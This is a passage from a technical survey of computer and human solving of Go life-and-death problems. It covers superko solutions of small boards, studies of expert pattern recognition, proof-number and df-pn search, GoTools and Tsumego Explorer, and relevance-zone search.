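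They used a basic ko rule because superko makes the calculation much more expensive. A program normally saves the result for each position and reuses it when other moves lead there. Under superko the two paths may leave different moves legal, so the saved result may be wrong. Randall, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Work Search*, were the first to solve 5×5 under the rule, in just over five hours. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, found a cheap way to tell when a saved proof is still valid, and their program needs about a minute and a half on a machine running 192 threads. It has now solved every board of up to 30 points with at least two rows. Some of Black's winning margins are:

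| Board | Points | Basic ko | Superko |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 4×6 | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| 5×5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4×7 | 28 | 28 | 12 |
| 3×10 | 30 | at least 6 | 8 |
| 5×6 | 30 | 4 | 4 |

The 4×7 result shows how a group's status can depend on the details of the rules. Kharma and Schintke replayed the best line that van der Werf and Winands had published, and found that White can do better at move 26. If Black attacks in the natural way, White captures a stone in a ko. Black cannot retake it, because that would recreate an earlier position, and any other move on the board would leave Black's group with one liberty. Black passes, White passes, and the game ends with White's stones still in place. Under the older rules, Black's pass lifts the ban on retaking the ko, and Black then retakes it and captures everything.

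Superko also undermines some shortcuts that programs use. White still cannot capture black stones that pass Benson's test, but Black may not own the space they surround, because Black may have to capture white stones there and superko can forbid the capture. Solvers also often skip moves that fill a player's own eye, since these are normally pointless. On a 1×12 board, however, one of Black's winning lines depends on such a move. White then captures three stones, but the sacrifice changes which positions can recur later.

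Kharma and Schintke found that the work grows about tenfold for every two or three extra points. They estimate that a 6×6 board would take at least 10¹⁴ search steps, or about 50 days on one of their machines. If the work kept growing at the same rate, a full board of 361 points would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as much work as 30 points did.

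## Why people combine calculation with pattern recognition

A person reads far too slowly to search a position the way a solving program does. Strong players still solve hard life-and-death problems in a few minutes, and the usual explanation is that they combine calculation with a large memory for shapes. The argument goes like this:

1. In all but the smallest positions, a person has no time to try every sequence.
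2. Players therefore consider only a few moves at each turn.
3. Familiar shapes bring those moves to mind. They also let the player stop early, because the player already knows the status of the shape that a line has reached.
4. One changed liberty can reverse a shape's status, so the player has to check by calculation that the remembered answer fits the position.

If all this is right, a person needs both abilities, because there isn't time to calculate everything, and relying only on recognising shapes will sometimes lead to mistakes the person doesn't notice.

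In an invented but realistic problem, the solution takes 12 moves and each side has 8 plausible moves at every turn. That gives 8¹², or about 69 billion lines, and a person checking one line per second without a break would need more than 2,000 years. With 2 candidates at each turn, there are 4,096 lines, which would take a little over an hour. If the reader also picks the solver's right move at the first attempt every time, only the opponent's six turns branch, and 64 lines remain. Almost all of this reduction comes from leaving moves out, and any omitted move could be the reply that refutes the solution.

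Recognition alone also does badly over a long sequence. If a solver has to find six moves, and their first impression is right nine times out of ten for each move, the chance of getting all six right is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, assuming the errors are independent.

The argument for combining the two applies to readers who work at human speed, and even they don't always need both. Anyone can calculate the row of three in full, and anyone who has learned the square of four can recognize it as dead without calculating. A program that searches millions of positions may need pattern recognition much less.

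### One shape, three answers

The two-by-three rectangle in the corner shows why a remembered shape needs checking. In this diagram the left and bottom edges are edges of the board, and the outer white stones are safe:

```
O O O O .
X X X X O
a b c X O
d e f X O
```

Black's wall has no outside liberties. White plays b, Black resists with e, and White plays a. Black's move at c would now make an eye at f and threaten to capture the two white stones by playing d. But c leaves the wall with a single liberty, f, so White plays there and captures the wall, and Black's other moves fail too.

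Removing one of the white stones that touch the wall from outside gives the wall a liberty. After the same moves, White f is suicide, and Black lives. White has to start at e instead and fight a ko. With two outside liberties, the group is alive even if White moves first.

The inside of the group looks the same in all three positions, so a player who remembers only that a rectangle of six is alive will be right about just one of them. Even a player who has learned all three results has to count the liberties and, in a real game, work out whether either side can gain or remove one during the fight.

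### What players consider during a game

Saito and Yoshikawa (1996), in *A Protocol Study of Problem Solving in the Game of Go*, recorded players thinking aloud. The two opponents played over a computer network from separate rooms, so each could talk without the other hearing. Over twelve games, the players mentioned an average of 1.5 candidate moves per turn. They looked ahead on only about 20% of turns, between 1 and 11 moves deep, with an average of 4. They mostly followed one line, sometimes returning to it and going deeper, as chess players do.

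This is good evidence that people consider few moves, but it comes from whole games, in which many turns need no exact reading. The players may also have rejected other moves without mentioning them. Similarly, Gobet and Simon (1998) report in *Expert Chess Memory* that chess masters describing their thinking afterwards almost never mention the small clusters of pieces that other experiments suggest they perceive. The clusters may be too obvious to them or have no names.

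A single line of four moves also tests only one reply at each of the opponent's turns, whereas a solution tree must cover every reply. So for most of the game, these players relied on judgement and checked it only lightly.

Saito and Yoshikawa suggest that the main use of language in Go is to reduce the number of moves a player has to search. A term such as nakade stands for a purpose and a typical sequence, so a player who thinks of it already has an idea of where to look. *Relations between skill and the use of terms* (1999) offers some support from games in which pairs of players talked over their moves as a team. Expert partners in these games often used Go terms and understood each other without a full explanation, while intermediate players discussed their plans at greater length.

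How much people calculate also depends on the task. In *次の一手問題を用いた囲碁プレイヤの局面認識についての分析*, Takahashi, Ito and colleagues (2011) recorded the speech and eye movements of Go players as they chose the next move in given positions. Strong players looked over the whole board and chose more by the shape of the stones than by reading ahead. In earlier research, experts at shogi, the Japanese form of chess, kept their eyes near the centre of the board and read deeply. Life-and-death problems require more exact reading than most choices in a Go game, so they need separate experiments.

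### Four seconds per problem

The closest study, *Perception in TsumeGo under 4 Seconds Time Pressure* (Yoshikawa and Saito, 1996), tested only two players, a 6 dan and a 2 kyu. The 6 dan was much stronger, since kyu ranks count down to 1 as a player improves and dan ranks then count up. Each problem appeared on a screen for four seconds, and the player had to click on the first move within that time. A camera tracked the players' eyes through 311 problems of varying difficulty.

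Both players looked only at a small part of the board. When the 6 dan answered correctly, his eyes had usually reached the right point within 200 milliseconds, too soon for him to have calculated anything. The 2 kyu tended to look at several conspicuous points, such as places to cut or to threaten a capture, whether or not his answer was right. When the 6 dan was wrong, his eyes moved much like the weaker player's, over points that had little to do with the solution.

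When he clicked within two seconds, he had typically fixed on his chosen point within 300 milliseconds. He also gave the same point in different problems that shared part of a pattern, whether or not it was correct. Yoshikawa and Saito conclude that he knew many patterns but applied them loosely.

This player used familiar shapes to find moves almost at once, but some of those moves were wrong because the rest of the position differed. He had only four seconds and little chance to check, so the experiment cannot show how many of the mistakes he would have caught by calculating. Two players are also too few to show how skill affects reading in general.

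### How experts remember stones

The idea that experts see a position as a set of familiar clusters comes mainly from chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested three players, from a master to a novice. The players copied a position that stayed in view and, in a separate task, rebuilt one from memory after seeing it for five seconds. According to Gobet and Clarkson's *Chunks in expert memory*, Chase and Simon counted two pieces as part of the same chunk, a cluster remembered as a single unit, if a player placed them less than two seconds apart. A longer pause marked the start of a new chunk.

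The psychologist Judith Reitman tried the method on a Go master and a beginner in *Skilled perception in Go* (1976). As in chess, the master's advantage depended on the stones forming a meaningful position. But she could not identify the chunks from the pauses, because no single cut-off in pause length divided the stones consistently for either player.

Reitman also had players circle the stones that they felt belonged together. *Memory Performance of Master Go Players* (Burmeister, Saito and colleagues, 1997) reports that the clusters overlapped, whereas the chess work had led her to expect separate clusters or small ones nested inside larger ones. Overlap suits Go because a stone may form part of the wall around an eye and also belong to a block that the opponent threatens to cut off. A method that assigns each stone to one chunk would miss this overlap.

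Burmeister and colleagues also describe work by Marc Eisenstadt and Yaakov Kareev, who found evidence that players store a familiar pattern as a procedure to carry out, not just as a picture. In the same research, people remembered the same arrangement of stones differently depending on which of two board games they thought it came from. Both findings fit the claim that a shape brings moves to mind.

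Burmeister and colleagues tested three amateurs ranked between 6 and 8 dan. Each player watched the opening moves of professional games appear one at a time on a screen, then had to replay them in order, learning after each attempt whether it was right. Even when a new stone appeared every half second, the three made very few mistakes. In a harder version, two of them saw only the first stone and had to work out the following moves. Both sometimes entered several moves in a row without waiting for feedback, and the 8 dan was almost always right.

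The players' explanations of how they remembered the moves are less certain than the scores, because people do not always know how they remember something. The 8 dan said he made up a story as the stones appeared and remembered moves by their place in it. One of the 6 dans said he remembered what the players had been thinking. Strong players also report that the moves of very weak opponents are hard to remember because they "have no meaning". These accounts fit the measured results. The positions came from openings, with no captures, so the experiment shows that experts can predict normal moves, but not whether they can find the odd move that saves a group.

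### Brain scans

Brain imaging offers limited evidence. *Neural substrates in judgment process while playing go* (2005) reports on eight professionals and six amateurs who thought silently about life-and-death and opening problems during 60-second scans and answered afterwards. On the life-and-death problems, the professionals showed activity in the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain, and in the cerebellum. The amateurs showed extensive activity in areas involved in planning movements and processing visual space. The higher-ranked professionals showed particularly strong activity in the cerebellum.

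The researchers suggest that professionals rely on visual imagery and learned memory. That is plausible, but each of these brain regions takes part in many kinds of mental work. A scan averaged over a minute also cannot separate recognising a shape from the calculation that follows.

*Neural substrates for visual pattern recognition learning in Igo* (2008) studied people who had not learned the game. They simply looked at life-and-death problems in a scanner, received two hours of training, and looked at the same problems again several days later. The problems now activated additional brain areas, and the activity was greater in those who had learned more. Separate tests confirmed that they could recognise two eyes and solve the problems. People can thus begin to see life-and-death shapes after very little practice, though these beginners were still far from reading an unfamiliar position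 deeply.

### Recognition at every step

Chess researchers have argued over whether pattern recognition can explain looking ahead. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that recognising patterns could suggest moves only in the position on the board, so it could not explain the rest of the search. Gobet and Simon reply that Chase and Simon had never limited it this way. The player imagines a move, recognises patterns in the resulting position, and uses them to come up with ideas for the next move.

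*Searching for memories, Sudoku, implicit check-bits* describes much the same arrangement, in which a slow, logical search repeatedly uses a fast process that is sometimes wrong. A Go program does something similar when its search uses a policy network in each new position.

The row of three from earlier is an example in Go. In its longest line, Black captures two stones and is left with an eye of two points. An experienced player calculates the four moves to that position and stops, remembering that two points cannot become two eyes and so the group is dead. The full tree continues until White captures the group.

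Calculation and pattern recognition may be hard to separate even in principle. Hiromi Masunaga tested 263 male Go players aged 18 to 78, in a study whose abstract Shotwell (2008) reprints in *Some Updates and Commentaries*. Reasoning and working memory in Go were distinct from general reasoning and short-term memory. Older players tended to do worse on both kinds of test, but the age difference in the Go abilities shrank as skill increased and disappeared among the most expert players. The study compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that practice prevents decline. It does suggest that calculating well in Go depends on knowledge of Go and not simply on general ability.

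### Whether intuition is remembered calculation

*Exploring the brains of Baduk (Go) experts* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2013) describes intuitive judgement as the automatic recognition of patterns stored through long training. Chase and Simon thought that practice lets people perceive quickly what they once had to reason out slowly and consciously. One could conclude that intuition is only remembered calculation.

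Some pattern knowledge is remembered calculation. A player who calls the square of four dead, for example, is using a result that someone once worked out. But the 6 dan's mistakes did not come from recalling a correct calculation, which would have given a different move. He was applying what he knew about similar positions to a new one. Applying knowledge this way makes intuition useful on positions a player has never seen, but it also means the answer needs checking.

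Problem composers exploit the weakness of pattern recognition by choosing positions in which the natural move fails. Psychologists have studied a similar trap in chess, using positions with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Experts missed the better solution when the familiar one was available, but found it after a small change to the position ruled out the familiar one. Their first idea seems to have drawn their attention to the wrong part of the board.

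People use pattern recognition even on composed problems. Someone who has solved hundreds of them learns to expect a surprise and may try a sacrifice or a move on the edge early. Under-the-stones play, which looks absurd to a beginner, is a familiar pattern to an experienced solver, who may see the trick before working out whether it succeeds.

A correct first move is weak evidence that someone has read a problem. Players often say they knew the right point before calculating anything, and the 6 dan's eye movements make this believable. Yoshikawa and Saito did not ask him to refute the opponent's replies, so some of his correct answers may have been good guesses. A good guess may be enough to choose the next move in a game, since the player can think again after the opponent answers. It is much less useful for deciding whether to ignore an attack on a group and take a large point elsewhere.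 That decision depends on the group's status, and the player could lose the whole group by overlooking one reply.

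## Exhaustive search in enclosed positions

A player who considers two moves a turn may miss the one that matters. A program can avoid this by searching every move if the position is small enough, and the simplest way to keep a position small is to enclose it. By 2005, programs had been solving enclosed problems exactly for about 15 years, although moderately skilled players still beat them easily over a whole game.

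Kishimoto (2005), in *Correct and Efficient Search Algorithms in the Presence of Repetitions*, lists what a program needs to know about such a problem before it starts:

- who attacks, who defends and who moves first
- the crucial stones, of which the defender must save at least one block
- the region, a set of points inside which the players must move or else pass
- the attacker's stones around the region, which the program treats as safe

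The defender also succeeds by reaching a seki. Since the surrounding stones are safe, the rest of the board can affect the result only through ko threats. In the earlier row of three, each side has at most three moves to consider, plus a pass.

### GoTools

These definitions come from Thomas Wolf, a mathematician at Brock University in Canada, who wrote the program GoTools. *Search Versus Knowledge for Solving Life and Death Problems in Go* (Kishimoto and Müller, 2005) says that GoTools was the undisputed best program of its kind for 15 years.

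GoTools searches depth first. It plays a move and a reply, and continues down the same line until the crucial stones are safe or lost. Then it goes back to the most recent choice and tries the next move there. It stores the status of every position it solves.

Search time depends heavily on which moves the program tries first, because it must refute every losing move it tries before the right one.

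In *Optimizing GoTools' Search Heuristics using Genetic Algorithms*, Pratola and Wolf describe the hand-written rules that set this order. Each rule has a numerical weight, and 46 of the weights depend only on the current position. For example, a move gets a bonus if it completes an eye or cuts two weak blocks apart. A move two steps inside a possible eye also gets one, because a stone there may divide the space in two or stop the defender from dividing it.

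Ten more weights depend on what the search has already found. Moves that often won in other parts of the tree get a bonus. If a player's move fails because the opponent answers at b, the program next tries b for that player. This works in the row of three, where b is the right move for both sides.

None of these weights can change the answer, but another 14 weights can, because they let the program skip moves. In 2002 the online version had five speeds, each roughly twice as fast as the one before, and only the slowest was exact.

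To tune the weights, Pratola and Wolf used problems that a computer had generated at random, each with a single winning move. They bred successive sets of weights and kept those that ranked the winning move near the top. A set earned 20 points for ranking the winning move first, 13 for second and only 1 for fifth. This test is fast because it needs no search, and solving a problem can take 100 to 100,000 times as long as ranking its first moves.

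GoTools also has rules that recognise some groups as alive or dead without further search. In one of Kishimoto's test positions, these rules solve the problem before GoTools tries a move. Kishimoto's program had to examine 3,159 positions to reach the same answer.

Wolf later used GoTools to build the library of eyes described above, as he recounts in *Two Applications of a Life & Death Problem Solver in Go* (2007). A solver with such a database can look up an eye instead of reading it again. The computer scientist Tristan Cazenave built one for eyes of up to five points by three, and adding it improved his solver. Each entry took 32 bits, according to Kishimoto, whereas databases for chess endings and similar games need only one or two bits per entry. The extra bits store conditions outside the eye, such as the outside liberties that decide the status of the two-by-three rectangle in the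 corner.

Wolf first defined status simply, by a fixed procedure of searches, but had to refine the procedure because of the bent four in the corner.

### Proof numbers

The rules in GoTools rank moves by how promising they look, whereas proof-number search, which the computer scientist Victor Allis introduced in 1994, ranks them by how much work seems to remain. It gives each position a proof number and a disproof number. The proof number is the smallest number of unexamined positions that must turn out to be wins to prove that the solver can reach the goal. The disproof number is the smallest number that must turn out to be losses to prove that the solver cannot.

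An unexamined position starts with 1 for both. A position that the solver has won gets a proof number of 0 and a disproof number of infinity, and a lost position gets the reverse. The program works out all the other numbers from the positions one move further on:

| Whose turn | Proof number | Disproof number |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | minimum over the moves | sum over the moves |
| Opponent | sum over the moves | minimum over the moves |

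The solver needs only the cheapest winning move but must beat every reply. For a disproof the roles are reversed.

Take the row of three again, with White to move and kill:

```
. O O O O O .
O X X X X X O
O X a b c X O
```

White is the solver. This example leaves out White's pass to keep the tree small. Moves a, b and c each start with a proof number of 1 and a disproof number of 1, so the starting position has a proof number of 1 and a disproof number of 3.

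The program picks the move with the lowest proof number. All three are equal, so suppose it takes a. Black's reply at b makes two eyes, which refutes White a. The program then tries White b and finds three replies that it has not examined: Black a, Black c and Black elsewhere. White b now has a proof number of 3, while White c still has 1, so the program turns to c. Black b refutes that too. The tree now looks like this, with the proof number first:

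```
White to move                      3, 1
   White a (Black b lives)         ∞, 0
   White b                         3, 1
      Black a                      1, 1
      Black c                      1, 1
      Black elsewhere              1, 1
   White c (Black b lives)         ∞, 0
```

White must still beat three replies, and a single success for Black would refute the attack. The program examines Black a and finds that White c captures the group. That reply now has a proof number of 0, which lowers the number for White b, and for the starting position, to 2. Black c fails in the same way, which lowers both numbers to 1. The program then follows the long line in which Black plays elsewhere. When that line also ends in capture, the starting position's proof number reaches 0 and the problem is solved.

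The program briefly abandoned the correct move because White c appeared to need less work. The numbers count open positions but don't measure how much search each one needs, which can range from a single move to a huge tree. This kind of error slows the search but doesn't make the final answer wrong.

### Keeping the search in one place

Allis's method keeps the whole tree in memory and returns to the starting position after every step. Ayumu Nagai's depth-first version, known as df-pn, keeps working in one branch until another looks better. If the solver's best move has a proof number of 3 and the second best has 7, the program searches below the best move until that move's proof number reaches 8, then switches. In general, the limit for the best move is the smaller of the current position's own limit and the second-best proof number plus 1. A similar limit applies to disproof numbers.

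When df-pn leaves a position, it stores the position's proof and disproof numbers so that it can resume the search later. GoTools stores only positions it has solved, so it loses its partial results for the others. If df-pn runs out of memory, it can delete results that took little computation and recompute them when necessary.

Nagai developed df-pn for checkmate problems in shogi (Japanese chess), and his program solved all the known hard ones, including some with solutions of more than 300 moves. Kishimoto found that the standard version of df-pn failed on some easy Go problems. After a pass or a capture, a line of play can lead back to an earlier position. The program then adds that position's proof number to those of its own descendants, so the total exceeds the limit and the program backtracks before trying the move that would solve the problem. It can repeat this indefinitely.

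Kishimoto's correction leaves earlier positions out of the sum while other unsolved moves remain. In a test of 162 problems about making one eye, the corrected program solved 157 and the old one solved 150. The corrected program solved one position in 31,710 steps and about half a second, while the old one had not solved it after 14.8 million steps and five minutes.

### When stored results are wrong

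Repetition also causes the graph history interaction problem, the trouble with saved results discussed earlier under superko. Kishimoto used a form of superko that forbids a move only if it recreates an earlier position with the same player to move.

He found an example while running a version of the program that ignored the problem. In one line, Black could not play at a key point because the move would have repeated an earlier position, so the program stored a win for White. A second line led to the same arrangement of stones, but the repetition rule now stopped White from playing there instead of Black. The program still reused the stored win for White.

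Van der Werf's team had avoided such errors on the 4×4 board by storing a separate result for every path, and the search became more than a thousand times larger. Kishimoto and Müller's remedy costs much less:

1. If a proof involves no repetition, the program stores it and reuses it freely.
2. If the proof does involve a repetition, the program stores it together with a code for the moves that led to the position.
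3. When the search reaches the position by another path, the program replays the stored proof. It tries the winner's stored move at each turn and checks every reply.
4. If the proof still works, the program accepts it. Otherwise it treats the position as unsolved.

The method is fast because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. On the 157 problems the program solved, the extra work added about 12% to the running time and exposed 4,230 faulty stored results. The version that skipped this work still gave the right yes-or-no answers to all 157, but its solution tree was invalid for eight of them. In checkers, however, such faults made 26 of that version's disproofs incorrect.

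Long proofs take longer to replay, so Kharma and Schintke check the earlier positions in the new game instead. A stored proof can fail if the winner has to recreate one of those positions, because the ban on repetition makes the winning move illegal. If only the loser would recreate one, the proof is not harmed, because the loser has one option fewer. The proof must also not have relied on the ban to stop one of the loser's moves, and a further check covers areas that the program judged without playing them out. This method reduced the work by a factor of about 6,000 compared with reusing results only when the earlier positions were identical.

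A local search also has to allow for ko threats elsewhere on the board. Kishimoto's program first forbids both sides from retaking a ko immediately. If the result depends on that ban, the program searches again and lets the side that lost retake every time, as if it had unlimited threats. On a set of difficult problems with many kos, these second searches accounted for 41% of the work. GoTools can run several searches with different numbers of retakes, which gives a more detailed answer.

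### Search against knowledge

Before 2005, many researchers thought that a strong Go program needed extensive hand-coded knowledge, even for subproblems such as life and death. Kishimoto and Müller tested this view with Tsumego Explorer, which combined the corrected df-pn with a modest set of rules about Go.

Kishimoto's thesis reports a comparison with GoTools on two collections, with five minutes allowed per problem. The first was the hardest level in one volume of GoTools' own computer-generated problems. It had 283 positions, each tried with either colour moving first. The second had 81 positions, mostly by Müller, also tried both ways. In these the group already had one eye and needed another. Kishimoto removed every problem whose answer depended on the number of ko threats, since the two programs handle these differently. That left 418 problems in the first collection and 148 in the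 second. The times below cover the problems that both programs solved:

| | GoTools' problems (418) | One-eye problems (148) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by GoTools | 418 | 119 |
| Solved by Tsumego Explorer | 418 | 142 |
| Time, GoTools | 1,235 seconds | 957 seconds |
| Time, Tsumego Explorer | 448 seconds | 47 seconds |

Tsumego Explorer was 2.8 times as fast as GoTools on the first collection and about 20 times as fast on the second. It also solved every one-eye problem that GoTools solved.

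Much of Tsumego Explorer's lead on GoTools' own problems could come from programming. Anders Kierulf, who wrote the program SmartGo, had rewritten and improved GoTools in another programming language. His version ran about 3.4 times as fast as the original on problems from the same level, a larger gain than Tsumego Explorer's lead. But it failed on most of the one-eye problems that had defeated the original, so the search method probably made the difference on those. However, Müller, who made most of the one-eye positions, was Kishimoto's supervisor and co-author.

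Each program was faster on some problems. GoTools solved one in 0.08 seconds, while Tsumego Explorer took 0.44 seconds because it had to search more widely. On a one-eye problem, GoTools needed 121 seconds and Tsumego Explorer 0.14. Kishimoto attributes his program's advantage on hard problems to its more sophisticated search.

Tsumego Explorer still knew quite a lot about Go:

- It recognised pairs of finished eyes, including eyes of two points.
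- It recognised when the attacker's stones had two ways to connect to safety, so that the defender could not stop both.
- If one side threatened to win immediately, it considered only moves that answered the threat.
- It estimated how many moves the defender needed to make two eyes, and how many the attacker needed to prevent them. It used these estimates as the starting disproof and proof numbers, in place of 1.

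A wrong estimate in the last rule slows the search but cannot change the result. The other rules stop the search or remove moves from it, so they have to be correct. However, one of them makes Tsumego Explorer judge a certain kind of group dead, although the group lives with only two false eyes. Kishimoto left this case out because it is very rare.

The program also saved time by reusing its proofs. After refuting one attacking move, it tried the same refutation against the others before searching them properly. This worked in 42% of attempts on the GoTools problems. Many moves in a region don't affect the fight, so a refutation of one often works against another.

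Kishimoto measured how much these additions helped by adding them one at a time to a basic version. He kept the ko problems for this test, so the hardest GoTools level gave 566 problems. The basic version, with little more than a rule for recognising two eyes, solved 564 of them in 6,262 seconds, and the full program solved the same 564 in 808 seconds. The largest single gain came from making the attacker respond when the defender immediately threatened to form the second eye, which cut the time from 3,061 seconds to 1,480.

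The additions, most of which encoded knowledge of Go, made the program almost eight times as fast on this level. It was only 2.8 times as fast as GoTools there, so without them it would probably have been slower. The comparison shows that a solver does not need a very large set of hand-coded rules. But the winning program relied on a small amount of knowledge at nearly every step, so the result does not support the idea that search can do without it.

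### Checking the problem books

An exact solver is well suited to finding errors in published problems, like the one in Cho's dictionary. Wolf and Shen (2007) built a program called ScanLD on top of GoTools that takes a problem with its printed solutions, checks whether every move in every line is the best available, and reports any errors. A person could do the same by entering positions into a solver one at a time, but this would be tedious and error-prone.

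Wolf and Shen ran an exact search program on a Korean book of 500 problems and found many errors. *Checking Life & Death Problems in Go II* (Shen and Wolf, 2007) goes through them in 29 pages. The solutions it lists are only partly wrong, so a reader could still have learned the right first move from some of them. For checking solutions like these, exact search was already more reliable than the people who wrote and edited the book.

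### Someone has to draw the boundary

Kishimoto estimated that GoTools could solve positions with about 14 empty points in a reasonable time. Tsumego Explorer could solve positions with about 20, and its limit seemed to be between 22 and 27. A corner with a few open points on each side can easily exceed that.

Splitting a region into independent parts can make the search smaller. Kishimoto tried this with a related program that only looked for one eye. In a position made for the purpose, it examined 1,075 positions when it searched the parts separately and 334,718 when it searched them together. On ordinary one-eye problems, the running time fell by only about a sixth. The separate searches also miss some ko threats, because a threat in one part can decide a ko in another.

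A person had to mark the region before the search could start. If the region is too small, it may leave out an escape route or a useful move at the edge, and the program will give an exact answer to the wrong problem. If it is too large, the search may never finish. Even in the comparison of the two programs, GoTools sometimes had trouble identifying the enclosed area, and Kishimoto had to fill the outside with attacking stones. Müller prepared harder tests by taking problems from the *Igo Hatsuyoron* and sealing them off himself.

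In an open position, any legal move might matter, and a small difference far away can change the result. Shih and colleagues later tried Tsumego Explorer on 106 problems from a professional's book, and it solved 11.

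## Finding the part of the board that matters

A corner problem with 21 stones leaves 340 empty points on a 19×19 board. If the opponent moves first and has three turns, a solver that must answer every legal move has to cover 340 × 338 × 336 lines, or more than 38 million. If only ten of those points matter, it has to cover 10 × 8 × 6 lines, or 480.

*Lambda Depth-first Proof Number Search and its Application to Go*, by Yoshizoe, Kishimoto and Müller, compares searching only nearby moves with searching every legal move on 440 problems about capturing or saving a block in open surroundings. With a limit of a million search steps per problem, a df-pn program with added Go knowledge found the book's answer to 272 problems when it considered only moves near the stones in danger, and to 149 when it considered every legal move. However, an answer found by searching only nearby moves is not a proof,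 because the search can leave out a move that would change the result.

People avoid this by asking what happens if the opponent plays somewhere else. If White can make two eyes with the next move, a black stone on any distant point changes nothing, so the player can dismiss hundreds of replies after looking at one. This assumes that distant stones cannot interfere, and a program needs a way to verify that.

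### What a relevance zone is

The solver here is the side trying to live. For a position the solver can win, a relevance zone is a set of points such that the solver still wins however the rest of the board changes, as long as the contents of those points and the player to move stay the same.

It follows that the whole board is always a relevance zone and that adding points to a zone gives another zone, so a position can have many zones. Smaller zones are more useful because they rule out more replies.

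Shih and colleagues built a search around this definition. They count a position as won only when at least one of the stones to be saved is unconditionally alive, which the program checks with Benson's test. The safe blocks and the regions they enclose then form a relevance zone, because no stone outside them can affect their safety.

### Solving one reply and discarding the rest

Their first example is a small corner fight. The right and bottom edges of this diagram are edges of the board. Black is to move and White has to live. The surrounding black stones are only one possibility:

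```
. X X X X
X X O O O
X O b c O
X a O O d
```

The search goes like this:

1. Black tries a. White answers at b, which joins all the white stones into one block with eyes at c and d. The block is unconditionally alive. Its zone is the block and the two eyes, ten points in all, and a is not one of them.
2. Black's move was outside the zone, so it did no more than a pass would have done. White b works just as well against every other move outside the ten points, and the program discards them all. Only b, c and d remain.
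3. Black d is suicide, so it is illegal.
4. Black tries b, and White answers at a. White now has two blocks. Both border the eye at d and the space made up of b and c, so both are unconditionally alive. This zone has eleven points, including a. Black's move was inside it, so the program can cross off only that move.
5. Black tries c. White answers at a again and lives in the same way.
6. No replies are left, so White lives. The zone for the original position is the union of the zones found on the way: the seven white stones and the four lettered points.

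The program has examined three replies. On a full board the same three would be enough, although 350 points would lie outside the zone.

The saving can be larger when White has two separate ways to live. In the second example, White already has one eye and can make another on either of two sides. If Black plays on one side, White makes the eye on the other. Each of these wins has its own zone, and Black has no legal move where the two zones overlap. Any other black move therefore falls outside at least one zone, and the white reply that goes with that zone still works, so these two replies are enough to prove that White lives.

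### When a zone has to grow

Taking the union was enough in those examples, but captures and illegal moves can make it insufficient. To reuse a win in another position, White must be able to play the same moves there, and each move must change the zone in the same way. Shih and colleagues enlarge the zone in three situations:

- White's winning move captures some stones. The zone must then include those stones and the white stones around them. Otherwise the black stones might have an extra liberty in another position, and White's move would capture nothing.
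- A white block at the border has only one liberty inside the zone. Black could fill its outside liberties and then capture it. In one of their examples, this is how Black takes four white stones, so the program adds the block's second liberty to the zone.
- The proof relies on a black move being suicide. The zone must then include any black stones that the move would join, and the white stones around them. With a liberty elsewhere, those black stones would make the move legal.

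Each addition can make another one necessary, so the program repeats the checks until nothing changes. At worst, the zone grows to cover the whole board and saves no work. Hex, a game about connecting two sides of a board, has no captures or suicide, so a program never needs to expand zones this way.

### Lambda search tries the pass first

The idea of a relevance zone is older than this program. Thomsen (2000) described areas outside which extra stones of either colour cannot change the answer to a problem. He did so in a paper on lambda search, a method that sorts moves by how directly they threaten something. For an attacker trying to capture a block, the first few orders are:

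- order 0: a move that captures the block
- order 1: a move that leaves the block with one liberty, like each of Black's moves in a ladder
- order 2: a move that threatens to capture the block in a ladder

In general, a move has order n if the attacker could win with lower-order threats if the defender passed. The defender then needs to consider only moves that stop those threats, and there are often few such moves. An attacker who finds no win at one order may still have one at a higher order.

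Yoshizoe and colleagues combined these orders with df-pn. This raised the number of their capturing problems solved from 272 to 294 when the program searched the short list of moves, and from 149 to 207 when it searched every legal move. The gain was larger in the second case, where the program had more irrelevant moves to discard.

Lambda search has to try a pass to determine whether it narrows the search. If it doesn't, the effort is wasted, since passing is usually one of the weakest moves available. Sometimes one pass is not enough. To find White's second eye in the example with two sides, the program would have to let Black pass twice in a row.

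Relevance-zone search tries the strongest-looking moves first and determines afterwards which of them had no more effect than a pass, so it doesn't need a special pass move. This suits a program like AlphaZero, whose policy network already ranks strong moves first.

### Why a strong player makes a poor prover

AlphaZero's training rewards winning, but not winning quickly. If one move makes two eyes at once and another makes them after twenty more moves, both have the same value. Either move is fine in a game, but the slower one makes a proof larger because every extra turn for the opponent brings more replies to answer.

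Shih and colleagues developed a training method called Faster to Life, which rewards speed. The network estimates White's chance of becoming unconditionally alive within d moves, for every d from 1 to 30. If White lives on the 12th move from a position, the game counts as a win for limits of 12 or more and as a loss for shorter ones. During training, the program adjusts the limit so that White succeeds about half the time, because the network would learn little from a limit that was always easy or always impossible to meet.

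They tested the training and the zones separately and together. One set of 20 problems came from 7×7 kill-all Go, in which Black starts with two stones and White wins by making any group live. The other was 106 problems on the full board, taken from Cho's *Life and Death Dictionary*. The program had 500,000 search steps for each small problem and five minutes, or about 150,000 steps, for each large one:

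| | Neither | Faster to Life only | Zones only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 (20 problems) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| 19×19 (106 problems) | 0 | 6 | 36 | 68 |

The two methods work better together. One 7×7 problem took 255,314 steps with zones alone, 76,780 with the new training alone and 325 with both. A quick win probably uses fewer points, which makes its zone smaller and lets the program discard more replies.

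The 7×7 results are better evidence of the training's effect, because Shih and colleagues trained both networks themselves for that board. On the full board, the program without Faster to Life used a ready-made network from ELF OpenGo, which had learned from whole games. The Faster to Life network was trained on life-and-death problems from another book and received extra input marking the stones to be saved. Some of the increase from 36 to 68 could come from these differences. The ELF network with zones also solved one problem that no other version solved in time.

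Later solvers replaced the move limit with a more direct target, the size of the solution. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that predicts this size.

### Was the comparison with Tsumego Explorer fair?

Tsumego Explorer solved 11 of the same 106 problems, also with five minutes for each. It solved more than the programs without zones but far fewer than those with them.

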